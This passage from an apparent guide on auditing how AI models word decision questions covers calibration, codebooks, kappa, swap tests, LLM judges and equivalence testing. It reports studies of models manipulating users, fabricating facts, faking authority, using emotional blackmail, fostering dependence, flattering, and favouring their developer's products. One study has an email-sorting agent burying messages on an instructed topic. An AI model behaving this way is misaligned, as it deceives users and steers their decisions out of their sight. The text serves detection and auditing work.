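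*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 11 models on six sets of questions, with the main analyses fixed in advance. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% correct, and the gap depended on how hard the questions were. In one test, a model guessed the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and minimum age, and estimated the chance that its guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers calculated the true chance from US life tables. The models' average estimate of the chance of being within one year was 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, the average estimate was 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%.

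The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better on this test than the six ordinary chat models. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score 54.2%, while the chat models averaged 66.5% and 52.8%. The chat models also gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers. A model that gives only multiples of 5% can't give the owner a risk of 2 in 100, and rounding up to 5 in 100 would raise the calculated average outage cost from $6 to $15.

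All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be better calibrated. Small models may be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that usually report near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components, and adjusting these improved calibration substantially. But good calibration on test questions wouldn't show that a model can predict whether a particular shop will go offline. To check that, a developer would have to record the assistant's predictions and compare them with what happened.

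The size of the error matters even when the advice stays the same. Suppose the 98% in the shop question were the assistant's own guess and were 9 points too high, like the average in Michael and colleagues' study. Then 11 moves in 100 would cause an outage, at an average cost of $33 per move. Moving would still pay for itself in the first month on average, but the owner's chance of losing $300 would be more than five times what she had read.

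### Ranges and missing numbers

Even a rate calculated from counts can be uncertain. If 2 of 100 recorded moves caused an outage, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7% (a 95% confidence interval). With 200 outages in 10,000 moves, the interval narrows to between 1.7% and 2.3%.

IPDAS wants aids to describe such uncertainty, but Bonner and colleagues advise caution with ranges because people can find them unpleasant and hard to understand. A range may also put people off the option it describes, so if the question gave a range for the move and none for staying, some owners might stay just to avoid the vagueness. The assistant should include a range when some values in it would change a sensible user's decision. Otherwise, it can give the number of cases on record, as in "2 of the 100 moves on record caused an outage", which is short and doesn't overstate what anyone knows.

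Sometimes there is no honest number to give. The assistant should then say so, give the facts it does have and, if possible, offer a way to find out more:

> "I have no records of moves like this one, so I can't say how likely an outage is. An outage would cost you about $300 in sales. I can test the move on a copy of your shop first, which would take about an hour."

The software has to allow this answer. If a developer's template requires a probability in every prompt, the model will probably supply one. In Michael and colleagues' study, models answered "maybe", "I'm not sure" or something similar 54 times, and the researchers excluded these answers because they had no rule for scoring them. That was reasonable in a study of stated probabilities, but a developer who does the same will discard some honest answers.

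### Whether numbers do more harm than good

Some users will find these figures hard to follow. The OECD estimates that 19% of adults in 23 member countries can do only simple operations such as counting, sorting and basic arithmetic. Bonner and colleagues say patients should be able to get numbers, but accept that it is unclear whether numbers should always come first. However, people with weak number skills are more easily swayed by framing, mood and labels, so removing the figures and leaving only adjectives would hardly help them.

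It is more useful for the assistant to reduce the user's work by doing the arithmetic itself and leaving out any figure that couldn't change the decision. If the interface allows pictures, it can show 2 in 100 as 100 small squares with 2 coloured. Trevena and colleagues recommend displays like this, although the benefits in experiments are usually small to moderate.

Numbers can also make the assistant seem to know more than it does. One outage in 47 moves is 2.13%, but two decimal places would make a single outage look like a careful measurement. When there are records, rounding the number and naming its source mostly solve this problem. When there are none, any number would overstate what the assistant knows, so it shouldn't invent one. It shouldn't write "a small risk" either, because that is also a guess, though less obviously, and is harder to check later.

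### Why the average isn't enough

Of every 100 owners who move, 98 lose nothing and 2 lose $300 to an outage. The average loss is $6 per move, but no owner loses $6, so the question should not be shortened to "Moving saves $40 a month and costs $6 on average." A fixed $6 fee and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $60,000 have the same average cost, yet few people would treat all three as the same offer.

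A hosting company that moves 10,000 shops can plan around the average, because good and bad results will roughly balance out. The owner moves only once, so if she has $200 in the bank and rent due on Friday, she may sensibly refuse a bet that is good on average. After an outage, she would need seven and a half months of savings to recover the $300.

Research on lung cancer shows the same conflict. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients who could have had surgery and found them very reluctant to risk immediate death. When the researchers combined these attitudes with survival data, radiation seemed the better choice for several patients, even though surgery may offer a longer life on average. In the 1982 experiment, people found surgery more attractive when they saw life expectancy, an average, instead of the chances of being alive or dead at each stage. Replacing the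 chances with an average can therefore hide the risk a person cares about most and change their answer.

The $6 is still useful as a reason for the assistant's advice. It saves the owner a calculation and shows that the advice doesn't depend on an exact outage rate, because the average loss would exceed the first month's saving only if more than 13 moves in 100 caused an outage.

### The completed shop question

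With the figures added, the question reads:

> **Which host should your shop use?** Moving to the new host would save you $40 a month. Of every 100 such moves, 98 go smoothly and 2 cause an outage, which would cost you about $300 in sales. You could move back later, but you couldn't recover those sales. If you keep the current host, you avoid the risk of the move and pay $40 a month more than with the new host. The outage rate comes from records of 10,000 similar moves, and the $300 is my estimate from your recent sales. You can keep the current host, move to the new host tonight, decide later on a date you choose, ask for more information about both hosts, or type another answer. If you don't reply, your shop will stay on the current host. I recommend moving, because the average outage cost is $6 per move and you would save $40 in the first month. If losing $300 now would cause you serious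 trouble, the current host may suit you better.

This version is much longer than the original question. It would be too long for a $5 purchase, but it is probably worth the half-minute it takes to read when the decision could cost the owner $300. An auditor can also use it as the *reference wording*, the balanced version to compare with other versions of the question.

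## Checking the text of an assistant's queries

The completed shop question took several drafts and some arithmetic, but nobody edits the thousands of queries an assistant writes in daily use. A developer who wants to know how many of them steer users has to check a sample. A *framing audit* can start with this check, which needs logs, written rules and two careful readers, but no test participants.

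### Choosing the queries

The auditor should take real queries from the assistant's logs, because examples written for an audit tend to be better than what users see. It is better to sort the queries by stakes and take 50 from each group, with a mix of clarifying questions, menus, approval requests and questions about preferences, because a simple random sample can miss the queries that matter most. If 500 of last month's 10,000 questions concerned something serious, such as a payment or a deletion, a random sample of 100 would include about five of them.

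The mix matters because a model's behaviour in one kind of task is poor evidence of its behaviour in another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six language models in settings that included bargaining, debate and sales. They ranked the models by how often each manipulated others when its instructions permitted it, then compared the rankings across five settings. The average correlation was 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between debate and sales was negative (−0.54), and the most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. An audit of an assistant's shopping menus therefore can't show that its approval requests are neutral.

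For each query, raters need the screen as the user saw it, the conversation that led to it and the facts the assistant had. The auditor should take only one query from each conversation, since prompts from the same template will probably share the same fault.

### Writing the codebook

A codebook is a set of written rules for scoring. This one turns the four conditions of the working standard into questions that a rater can answer from the text and the screen:

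| Condition | What the rater checks |
|---|---|
| Facts | Does the query give the cost, the risk and any permanent effect of each option, including refusal? |
| Stability | Does it give both halves of each figure and describe the options in the same terms? |
| Advice | Is all praise in a labelled recommendation with a reason? |
| Refusal | How many steps does it take to accept, and how many to refuse? |

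The stability check is only a substitute for testing whether people's answers stay the same across wordings, because a rater can only look for wording that is likely to change those answers.

Raters also mark whether the query as a whole is leading. The codebook should include examples of difficult cases, such as "Shall I take the safe approach?", where "safe" could be a fact or advice. The auditor can find these cases by trying the rules on about 20 queries outside the sample, and should not change the rules after that.

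Two raters score every query separately. They shouldn't know which model or version wrote it, how the user answered or what the other rater marked. In *DarkBench* (2025), Kran, Nguyen and colleagues also shuffled the answer buttons for their human raters, so that raters wouldn't favor a label because of its position.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose each rater marks 25 of the 100 queries as leading, and they agree on 86:

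| | Rater B: leading | Rater B: not leading |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: leading** | 18 | 7 |
| **Rater A: not leading** | 7 | 68 |

Agreement of 86% sounds high, but two people who marked 25% of queries at random would also agree most of the time. Both would mark a query as leading 6.25% of the time (25% × 25%), and neither would do so 56.25% of the time (75% × 75%), for a chance agreement of 62.5%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

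> kappa = (86 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5) ≈ 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A kappa of 0.63 counts as "substantial" on a widely used scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, though they called its cut-offs arbitrary. With only 100 queries, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.81.

The table is more informative than the label because it shows that both raters marked only 18 of the 32 queries that at least one of them marked as leading. This agreement is good enough to estimate roughly how common leading queries are, but not to judge a particular query leading on one rater's mark or to rank two versions of an assistant that differ by a few points.

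Kappa also falls when the fault is rare. If each rater had marked only 10 queries and the two had still agreed on 86, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be 0.22. An auditor should therefore publish the whole table.

The raters then discuss the 14 disputed queries, and another person decides any they can't settle. The published kappa should come from the original marks, because people agree more after they have talked. If the discussion exposes a bad rule and the auditor changes it, the raters should score the whole sample again.

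Suppose the final count is 15 leading queries among the 50 with high stakes and 10 among the 50 with low stakes. The rates are 30% (95% interval 19% to 44%) and 20% (11% to 33%). The gap of 10 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from −7 to 27, so the auditor can't conclude that the high-stakes queries are worse. High-stakes queries make up half the sample but only 5% of all 10,000 queries, so the overall estimate has to weight each group by its share of the total. The weighted rate is 20.5%, with an interval of about 10% to 31%, compared with 25% unweighted.

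If raters found no leading queries in a random sample of 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, or 360 queries a month.

### The swap test

Some slants are hard to see in a single query but easier to see when compared with a query the assistant wrote about the same facts with a different preference. In a swap test, the auditor keeps the facts fixed and changes the assistant's hidden instructions about which option to favour. For the shop, the auditor instructs the assistant to favour moving in one set of runs and staying with the current host in another. Raters who don't know the instructions score how far each query leans, from −1 (entirely towards the current host) to +1 (entirely towards moving).

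Suppose the average scores are +0.30 and −0.20. The difference is 0.50, a quarter of the scale, so the instruction has clearly affected how the assistant describes the hosts. The auditor should remove any labelled recommendation before the raters see the text, because an assistant may change its advice without changing its description. In that case, the difference would be close to zero.

The auditor also needs runs with no preferred option, to find any lean the model has by itself. If these runs average +0.15, for example, the model leans towards moving without being told to, even though the midpoint of the two scores is close to zero, at +0.05. In that case, the instruction to favour the current host changes the model's wording more than twice as much as the instruction to favour moving does.

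Part of that lean may come from the facts, since a saving of $40 a month looks attractive however evenly the assistant describes it. Raters should therefore also score the reference wording, without knowing which wording is the reference. If it also scores +0.15, the model's wording has added no lean.

A model words the same question differently each time, so each condition needs a few dozen queries. With 50 queries per condition and a score standard deviation of 0.4, the difference of 0.50 would have a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.66.

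Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *CogManip*. The models they tested advised a simulated user over four turns, and a judge scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue an outcome, such as steering the user to one option or prolonging the conversation, its score rose by 0.70 for encouraging dependence and by 0.36 for emotional blackmail. When they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, those scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4.

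Their results also show why the auditor should include runs without a preference. DeepSeek's scores for fabricating information and faking authority were highest when it had neither instruction. An auditor who tested only the two opposing instructions would have underestimated both problems.

In Zaman and colleagues' sales task, a model answered a buyer's questions about a product, and software checked the answers against the product's true record. The product's quality affected the rate of false and misleading answers more than the instructions or incentives did. A swap test should therefore also include cases where the facts count against the favoured option. If the new host really is better, an assistant can favour it without slanting anything.

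### Language models as judges

Two people can read 100 queries, but not everything each new version of an assistant writes. A separate language model can act as a judge, applying the codebook to each query and returning a mark. Before relying on the judge, the auditor has to check whether its marks match people's.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a full set of checks for a judge model: agreement among human raters, and the judge's agreement with itself on repeated runs, with other models, and with the human raters. The comparison between the judge and the human raters matters most, because a judge can be consistently wrong and other models can share its mistakes.

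According to *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the level of agreement among human raters sets a practical limit on how well a judge can be expected to agree with them. On the shop audit, a judge whose kappa with the raters was about 0.63 would be doing roughly as well as another trained reader.

*NC-Bench* (2026), a test of conversational skill, gives an example of the procedure. Without seeing the judge's labels, a person labelled 60 replies from a sample weighted toward the kinds of reply that models often got wrong. The person and the judge agreed on 95% of pass-or-fail results, with a kappa of 0.90. With only 60 replies, the agreement rate has a margin of error of several percentage points. It is also easier to decide whether a chatbot repeated itself when asked to than whether a question steers the user.

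Even a fairly accurate judge can give a misleading rate of leading queries. Suppose it catches 80% of leading queries and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 20% of queries are leading, it will flag 24%, which is close to the true rate. If only 5% are leading, it will flag 13.5%, and about 70% of those flags will be wrong. The auditor can use the human sample to estimate both error rates and correct the total, but a person should check each flagged query before anyone treats it as a fault.

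Judges also have biases. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which model judges were affected by the order of the responses and preferred their own outputs. An auditor can show any pair of texts in both orders and use judges from more than one developer. Comparing the judge's errors across model families also helps. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* did this for one judge, whose scores exceeded human scores by 0.33 points for work produced with GPT models and 0.15 for work produced with Claude. The difference between those two gaps could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the result doesn't rule out a small bias.

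### DarkBench and later benchmarks

DarkBench measures how often models produce dark patterns in conversation. Kran and colleagues wrote 660 prompts meant to draw out six of these patterns and collected one reply to each from 14 models. Three other models judged the replies, and people checked the judges on 1,680 examples. Agreement between the judges and people varied greatly by category:

| Category | What counts | Average rate | Kappa, judges against people |
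|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text while rewriting it | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
| User retention | Tries to become the user's friend | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Harmful generation | Produces harmful content | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Anthropomorphism | Presents itself as a person | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
| Brand bias | Favours the developer's own products | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Sycophancy | Bends the truth to suit the user's beliefs | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |

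The average across categories was 48%, with models ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The prompts were designed to provoke the behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. In one, a lonely user asks the model to be a friend. Developers have also since replaced these models.

Sneaking and brand bias are the most relevant categories for decision queries, because an assistant may distort what a user said when it sums up the choice, or may recommend its own developer's paid plan. They are also the categories in which all three judges agreed only moderately with people, so the 79% is less reliable than it looks. The Gemini judge was more lenient than the others towards Gemini models on brand bias. It also agreed with people on 89% of the sycophancy examples but had a kappa of only 0.27, which can happen when a fault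 is rare.

*CogManip* covers newer models and longer conversations. Yue and colleagues ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios, including purchases and life decisions, and added up the scores for the 15 strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it is about as generally capable. The judge was GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, so that result is worth checking with another developer's model. No model flatly denied a fact in any of the 13,000 conversations. Flattery and more covert tactics were much more common and are harder for a judge to identify.

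Neither benchmark specifically tests the questions an assistant asks before it acts. A developer can use their definitions and scenarios but still needs a sample of the assistant's own questions.

### Whether simulated users can replace people

Recent studies suggest that language models playing users don't react to wording as people do, at least not reliably. Showing each wording to a thousand such models and counting their answers would avoid recruiting anyone, but it may not measure how framing affects real users.

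Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev, a model built to choose between set options and give a probability for each. On the disease problem, 100% of its answers favoured the sure option when the wording described lives saved, and 97% did when it described deaths. In an adapted version of the problem, it chose the sure option every time under both wordings. An auditor who counted Jev's choices would have found a framing effect of 3 percentage points in the first version and none in the second, compared with 50 points among Tversky and Kahneman's students.

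The model's probabilities don't solve the problem. The loss wording raised the probability of the gamble by 34 points on average in the original version, the same direction as in people, but lowered it by 11 points in the adapted version. The model may have seen the famous problem in training, though the study doesn't establish this. Jev wasn't built to imitate people either, but the result is a reason not to validate simulated users on textbook examples.

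Shopping agents give a more direct comparison. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models and 30 people the same 50 pairs of products, sometimes with a nudge such as "This product is a best seller!" under one of them. The nudges raised people's chance of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points. For the models, the effect ranged from −4.0 to +37.2 points:

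| | Effect of a nudge | Effect of viewing a product first |
|---|---|---|
| People | +9.9 | +4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +37.2 | −9.2 |
| GPT-5 | +13.4 | +16.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +0.5 | +88.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.7 | −35.4 |

In this like-for-like test, nudges affected 9 of the 17 models less than they affected people, although Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people across all the dimensions they measured. The models are too sensitive in some cases and not sensitive enough in others, so an auditor can't correct their answers with a single adjustment. The human figures are also uncertain because they come from only 30 participants.

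Giving each simulated user a personality may not help. Cherep and colleagues found that models followed nudges presented as expert recommendations almost every time when told that the user valued such recommendations, and that the effect nearly disappeared when the user distrusted experts. People with these opinions would probably vary more.

Small changes in a prompt can also reverse a model's choice, as Gu, Wang and Han (2025) found in *Alignment Revisited*. They asked each model for its general principle, using ten paraphrases of the question, then compared that principle with the model's choices in specific situations. Some of those situations changed the facts as well as the wording, so not all the reversals are framing effects. Still, an auditor who tests each wording of a query with only one prompt could mistake a quirk of the model for an effect of the query.

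Models are somewhat better at predicting people than at standing in for them. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people talked to an AI assistant about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief before and after. The best models' predictions of the change in belief correlated with the real change at about 0.3 to 0.5, which accounts for 9% to 25% of the variation between people. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little.

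Simulated users are still useful for finding faults in a query before people see it. A developer can give a model only the text of the query and ask what will happen if the user says no. If the model can't answer, the query has probably left something out. A developer can also use simulated users to choose which of 50 wordings to test on people, but an audit shouldn't report the results as human framing effects.

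### What a text audit misses

Raters can easily overlook a missing option. To guard against this, a rater can read the task and list the reasonable options before seeing the assistant's menu. This won't catch all steering, because an assistant can also steer the user by the order of its questions, as Banchio and colleagues' model shows.

An auditor who controls the task can measure omissions directly. In another of Zaman and colleagues' tests, an agent sorted 20 emails for a product manager under hidden instructions that discouraged it from passing on messages about a certain topic. The researchers knew which emails the manager should see, so they could compare how often the agent buried important emails on that topic with how often it buried other important emails. Someone who read only the emails that reached the manager could not have noticed the omissions. When the instructions permitted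 manipulation, the difference exceeded 25 percentage points for four of the six models, while Claude's was close to zero in nearly every condition.

False facts are just as hard to spot. "Of every 100 such moves, 2 cause an outage" would sound as neutral if the true figure were 12. Raters need access to the records behind each number, and the codebook should have a mark for "could not verify". Without that mark, raters will probably pass any claim that sounds reasonable.

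The text also can't show whether a slant changed anyone's decision. When Shen and colleagues applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion to conversations with real people, the scores didn't correspond to how much people's beliefs changed. *CogManip* found a strong negative correlation (−0.89) between manipulation scores and the simulated user's resistance, but GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations. The correlation was also calculated from averages for each model and type of scenario, which hide the variation between conversations.

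An auditor can look for such effects by recording a decision right after the wording that might influence it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) placed dark patterns at set points in otherwise natural conversations. After each one, participants accepted or declined the assistant's suggestion, or chose between named brands.

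## Testing the wording on people

The simplest way to find out whether slanted wording changes people's decisions is to word one question several ways, show each version to a different random group and compare the answers.

### Three wordings of one question

The shop's original question has too many faults to be worth testing, so suppose that the developer has fixed them. The assistant now gives the same facts, menu and recommendation as the reference wording, but it still writes its own opening line. The auditor adds a mirrored wording, which uses the same device to push the other way:

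| Version | Opening line |
|---|---|
| Assistant's wording | "Would you like to save $40 a month on hosting?" |
| Reference wording | "Which host should your shop use?" |
| Mirrored wording | "Would you like to avoid a possible $300 loss from an outage?" |

Software randomly assigns each participant to a version, so cautious and bold owners are about equally common in every group. If the answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is the likely cause. Comparing the assistant's logs from before and after the wording changed gives much weaker evidence. If the new wording appeared in December, for example, owners may have refused the move because of Christmas sales.

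Each participant sees only one version, as a user would. Someone who saw two might notice the difference and try to answer consistently.

For each group, the auditor calculates the share of people who choose "Move to the new host tonight", out of everyone in the group, including those who decided to wait or asked for more information. One opening line might make hesitant owners more likely to postpone, and the groups would no longer be comparable if the auditor left them out.

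If the auditor tested only the two slanted wordings, they could measure the difference in responses but couldn't tell which wording was further from the balanced version. Responses to the balanced version may not fall midway between the other two. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival rates, with or without death rates, were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only death rates. The review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* describes a similar study, in which people found a more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable under the negative wording than under the positive or mixed one. An auditor who compared only the positive and mixed wordings might have concluded that framing didn't matter.

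### Participants, stakes and scenarios

Participants should resemble the assistant's users, so the shop question needs people who run small online shops, even if they cost more to find. Students are easier to recruit, and *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2013) found a significant framing effect in all five medical decisions it tested on 500 of them. But few students have paid for web hosting or lost a day's sales.

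Research participants may also read more carefully than users do. Wu and colleagues recruited people through the research platform Prolific and required an approval rate of at least 90% on earlier surveys. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the consent screen asked participants to answer carefully, which an ordinary approval prompt doesn't do. Wu and colleagues also cite research in which people who first answered questions about their attitudes to privacy became more cautious throughout the study, so questions about trust in AI or tolerance for risk should come after the decision.

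Hypothetical decisions are cheap to study, but participants lose nothing by choosing badly. An auditor can add small real stakes by giving each participant a $5 bonus. Choosing to move the imaginary shop adds 40 cents to the bonus but carries a 2% chance of losing $3. These amounts are a hundredth of those in the owner's decision, and people may still worry less about losing $3 than $300.

A test on live users has real stakes, but it exposes them to wording that the auditor suspects of steering them. The auditor should at least get their consent to the study. The consent form can describe the topic generally, for example as "working with an AI assistant", and the auditor can explain the different wordings afterwards. Nobody should see a deliberately slanted question about a real action that they can't undo.

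After the decision, participants should answer a few comprehension questions, such as "Of every 100 such moves, how many cause an outage?" Asking earlier would send them back to the text and might weaken the effect being measured. If one wording leaves more people with the wrong answer, that is a fault in itself. If many people in every group get it wrong, they may not be reading. Careless answers make framing effects look smaller. If 30% of participants choose at random, a true effect of 8 points shrinks to 5.6. The main result should still include everyone, since excluding people who misunderstood can unbalance the groups.

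As in the text check, the audit needs several scenarios, including some where the facts favour refusing. The trial in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* gave each medical student three summaries of medical research on different topics. For example, one group read that a treatment was effective for 4 people in 10, and the other group read that it was ineffective for 6 in 10. Several answers from one person give less information than the same number from different people. If 400 people answer three questions each, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, the 1,200 answers give about as much information as 750 independent ones.

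Before collecting any data, the auditor should register a plan that fixes the wordings, the number of participants, the outcome, any exclusions and the equivalence margin. Without a plan, the auditor can too easily find the result they prefer. An auditor who tests 20 harmless wordings at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so the plan should also specify a correction for multiple tests. A developer auditing its own assistant is tempted to stop recruiting as soon as the difference looks small.

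### The shop result

Suppose 400 people see each version. Under the assistant's wording, 56% choose to move, compared with 48% under the reference wording. The framing effect is 8 percentage points, and its uncertainty depends on the number of people:

> standard error = √(0.56 × 0.44 / 400 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 400) ≈ 3.5 percentage points
>
> 95% interval = 8 ± 1.96 × 3.5 ≈ 1 to 15 percentage points

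The interval excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant. But the true effect could be anywhere from hardly worth correcting to large enough to change the answers of about one owner in seven.

Suppose 46% choose to move under the mirrored wording. This is 2 points below the reference, with an interval from 9 points below to 5 above. The line about avoiding a loss seems to have less effect than the line about saving money, but the experiment is too small to confirm this.

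### Why "no significant difference" proves little

If the auditor had recruited only 100 people per version and got the same percentages, the interval would run from about −6 to 22 points, which includes zero. The auditor could then report "no significant difference" between the wordings, although the assistant's question had not changed. A developer who needs only a non-significant result can get one by running a smaller study.

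Researchers often make this mistake without any such motive. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal. In almost all of them, the only support for this claim was a non-significant result.

An experiment's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Near 50% acceptance, detecting a 5-point effect with 80% power takes:

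> people per group = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Here 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when half the people say yes, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With 400 people per group, an experiment would miss a true 5-point effect about 70% of the time.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

Equivalence testing makes the opposite assumption, that the effect is too large to ignore, and requires the data to rule this out. Lakens traces the method to drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

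With an equivalence margin of 5 points, the auditor runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect of −5 or lower and one to rule out an effect of +5 or higher. The wording passes only if both tests succeed. The auditor can more easily check that the whole 90% interval lies between −5 and +5, which gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error in one direction.

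Together with the ordinary significance test, this gives four possible results. The examples below are invented, and the last is the shop experiment:

| People per group | Observed effect | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 | −2.8 to 8.8 | −3.9 to 9.9 | Undecided |
| 1,713 | 1 | −1.8 to 3.8 | −2.3 to 4.3 | Negligible |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0.6 to 3.4 | Real but negligible |
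| 400 | 8 | 2.2 to 13.8 | 1.1 to 14.9 | Real, and possibly too large |

The shop's wording doesn't pass. The auditor can't be sure that the wording's effect exceeds 5 points, but passing requires evidence that the effect is smaller than 5 points.

Very large samples can reveal effects that are real but negligible. *Introduction to Equivalence Testing with TOSTER* uses data on sex differences in the mathematics scores of 7 million US students. In the second grade, the difference was 0.06 standard deviations, about 20 times its standard error. Chance can't explain that difference, but the researchers had defined differences below 0.1 as trivial.

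Showing equivalence takes slightly more people than detecting an effect of the same size:

> people per group = 2 × 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,710

Lakens gives 1,713 people per group for a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, or 5 percentage points when acceptance is near 50%. This assumes that the true effect is zero. If it is 2 points, only 3 points separate it from the margin, and the auditor needs about 3,400 people per group. The shop experiment, with 400 per group, could not have passed, because even if both groups had accepted at the same rate, the 90% interval would have extended 5.8 points in each direction, beyond the 5-point margin.

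In Hossain and colleagues' study of approval prompts, reviewers who saw the consequence of an action approved slightly fewer legitimate requests than reviewers who saw the same facts in a log. The adjusted difference was −1.7 points, with an interval from −10.9 to 7.5. The researchers therefore wrote that they couldn't claim, within a five-point margin, that the new prompt did no harm to legitimate work.

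An equivalence test can mislead if a badly run experiment hides a real effect. Participants may not read the question, or a software fault may cut off the opening line on phones. An auditor can check for such problems by adding a group that sees an obvious push, such as a menu with "Move tonight" already selected. If even that doesn't change people's choices, the experiment probably can't detect steering, and a small difference between the other wordings doesn't show that they affect people equally.

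### Who sets the margin

The choice of margin can decide the result of an audit. When researchers have no practical or theoretical reason for a particular margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest one their sample can reliably test. With 100 people per group, this is 0.41 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points when acceptance is near 50%. A measured effect of 8 points would pass in a study of that size, because its 90% interval, from −4 to 20, lies within the margin.

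That may be reasonable in basic research, where someone who cares about smaller effects can run a larger study. Lakens accepts that it doesn't show an effect is too small to matter to anyone. But users of an assistant can't run a larger study, and a developer shouldn't get a wider margin by spending less. Perneger and his co-authors take a similar view of how large a difference a medical trial should aim to detect. They think this should depend on the type of outcome and the treatment's side effects, but not on its cost or on logistical difficulties.

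In drug development, regulators often set the margin. No regulator does this for an assistant's questions, so the choice may fall to the developer, who benefits from a wide margin if acceptances bring in money. It would be better for an outside auditor or a panel of users to set it. The panel doesn't need statistics to answer a question such as "If 10,000 owners see this query, how many changed decisions would you tolerate because of the wording alone?" An answer of 500 means a margin of 5 percentage points, and 100 means a margin of 1.

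The margin, meaning the largest wording effect that counts as negligible, should depend on the stakes. Wording that leads 500 owners to pick a different name for a temporary folder does them no harm, but wording that leads 500 to delete a customer database might lose them their businesses. Stricter margins require many more people. Halving the margin quadruples the number needed, and a margin of 2.5 points takes about 6,850 people per group, while a margin of 1 point takes about 42,800. When an audit of that size is impossible, the developer should admit that nobody has shown the effect to be negligible. Making the action easier to undo may then protect users more than another experiment would.

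A margin in percentage points can also be too wide when nearly everyone accepts, as they do with routine approval requests. If 3% of people refuse under the reference wording and 1% under the assistant's, the difference is only 2 points, but the assistant's wording has cut refusals by two-thirds. For such requests, the auditor should define the margin as a share of refusals under the reference wording.

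### Accurate summaries that shift opinion

Accurate text can change opinions even when nobody has asked a model to persuade. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,912 people in the US to four groups. Everyone read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and 1968 student protests for greater representation of ethnic minorities in universities. One group read text from Wikipedia. The other three groups read accurate summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, written with its default framing, a liberal framing or a conservative framing, respectively.

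After each text, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Text | Average score | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 |

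The default summaries moved opinion about as far as the deliberately conservative ones did, but in the opposite direction. The shift was 0.14 standard deviations, or roughly 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that about half of people answer yes to. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval would be about 0.01 to 0.27 standard deviations, so the effect is as uncertain as the one in the shop example.

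The researchers registered the experiment in advance and corrected for multiple tests. But when they analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but the researchers also found moderate evidence of no effect in each. The result for the liberal summaries is more secure because they shifted opinion in all three groups.

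The comparison also depends on Wikipedia being neutral, which it may not be. The results would be the same if GPT-4o's summaries were balanced and Wikipedia's text made readers slightly more conservative. The texts may also include different facts, so framing may not explain the whole shift. An audit has the same problem if its reference wording is slanted, which is another reason to have raters score that wording first.

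AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the study, describes the effects as modest but suggests they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment can't confirm this, because each person read only two summaries.

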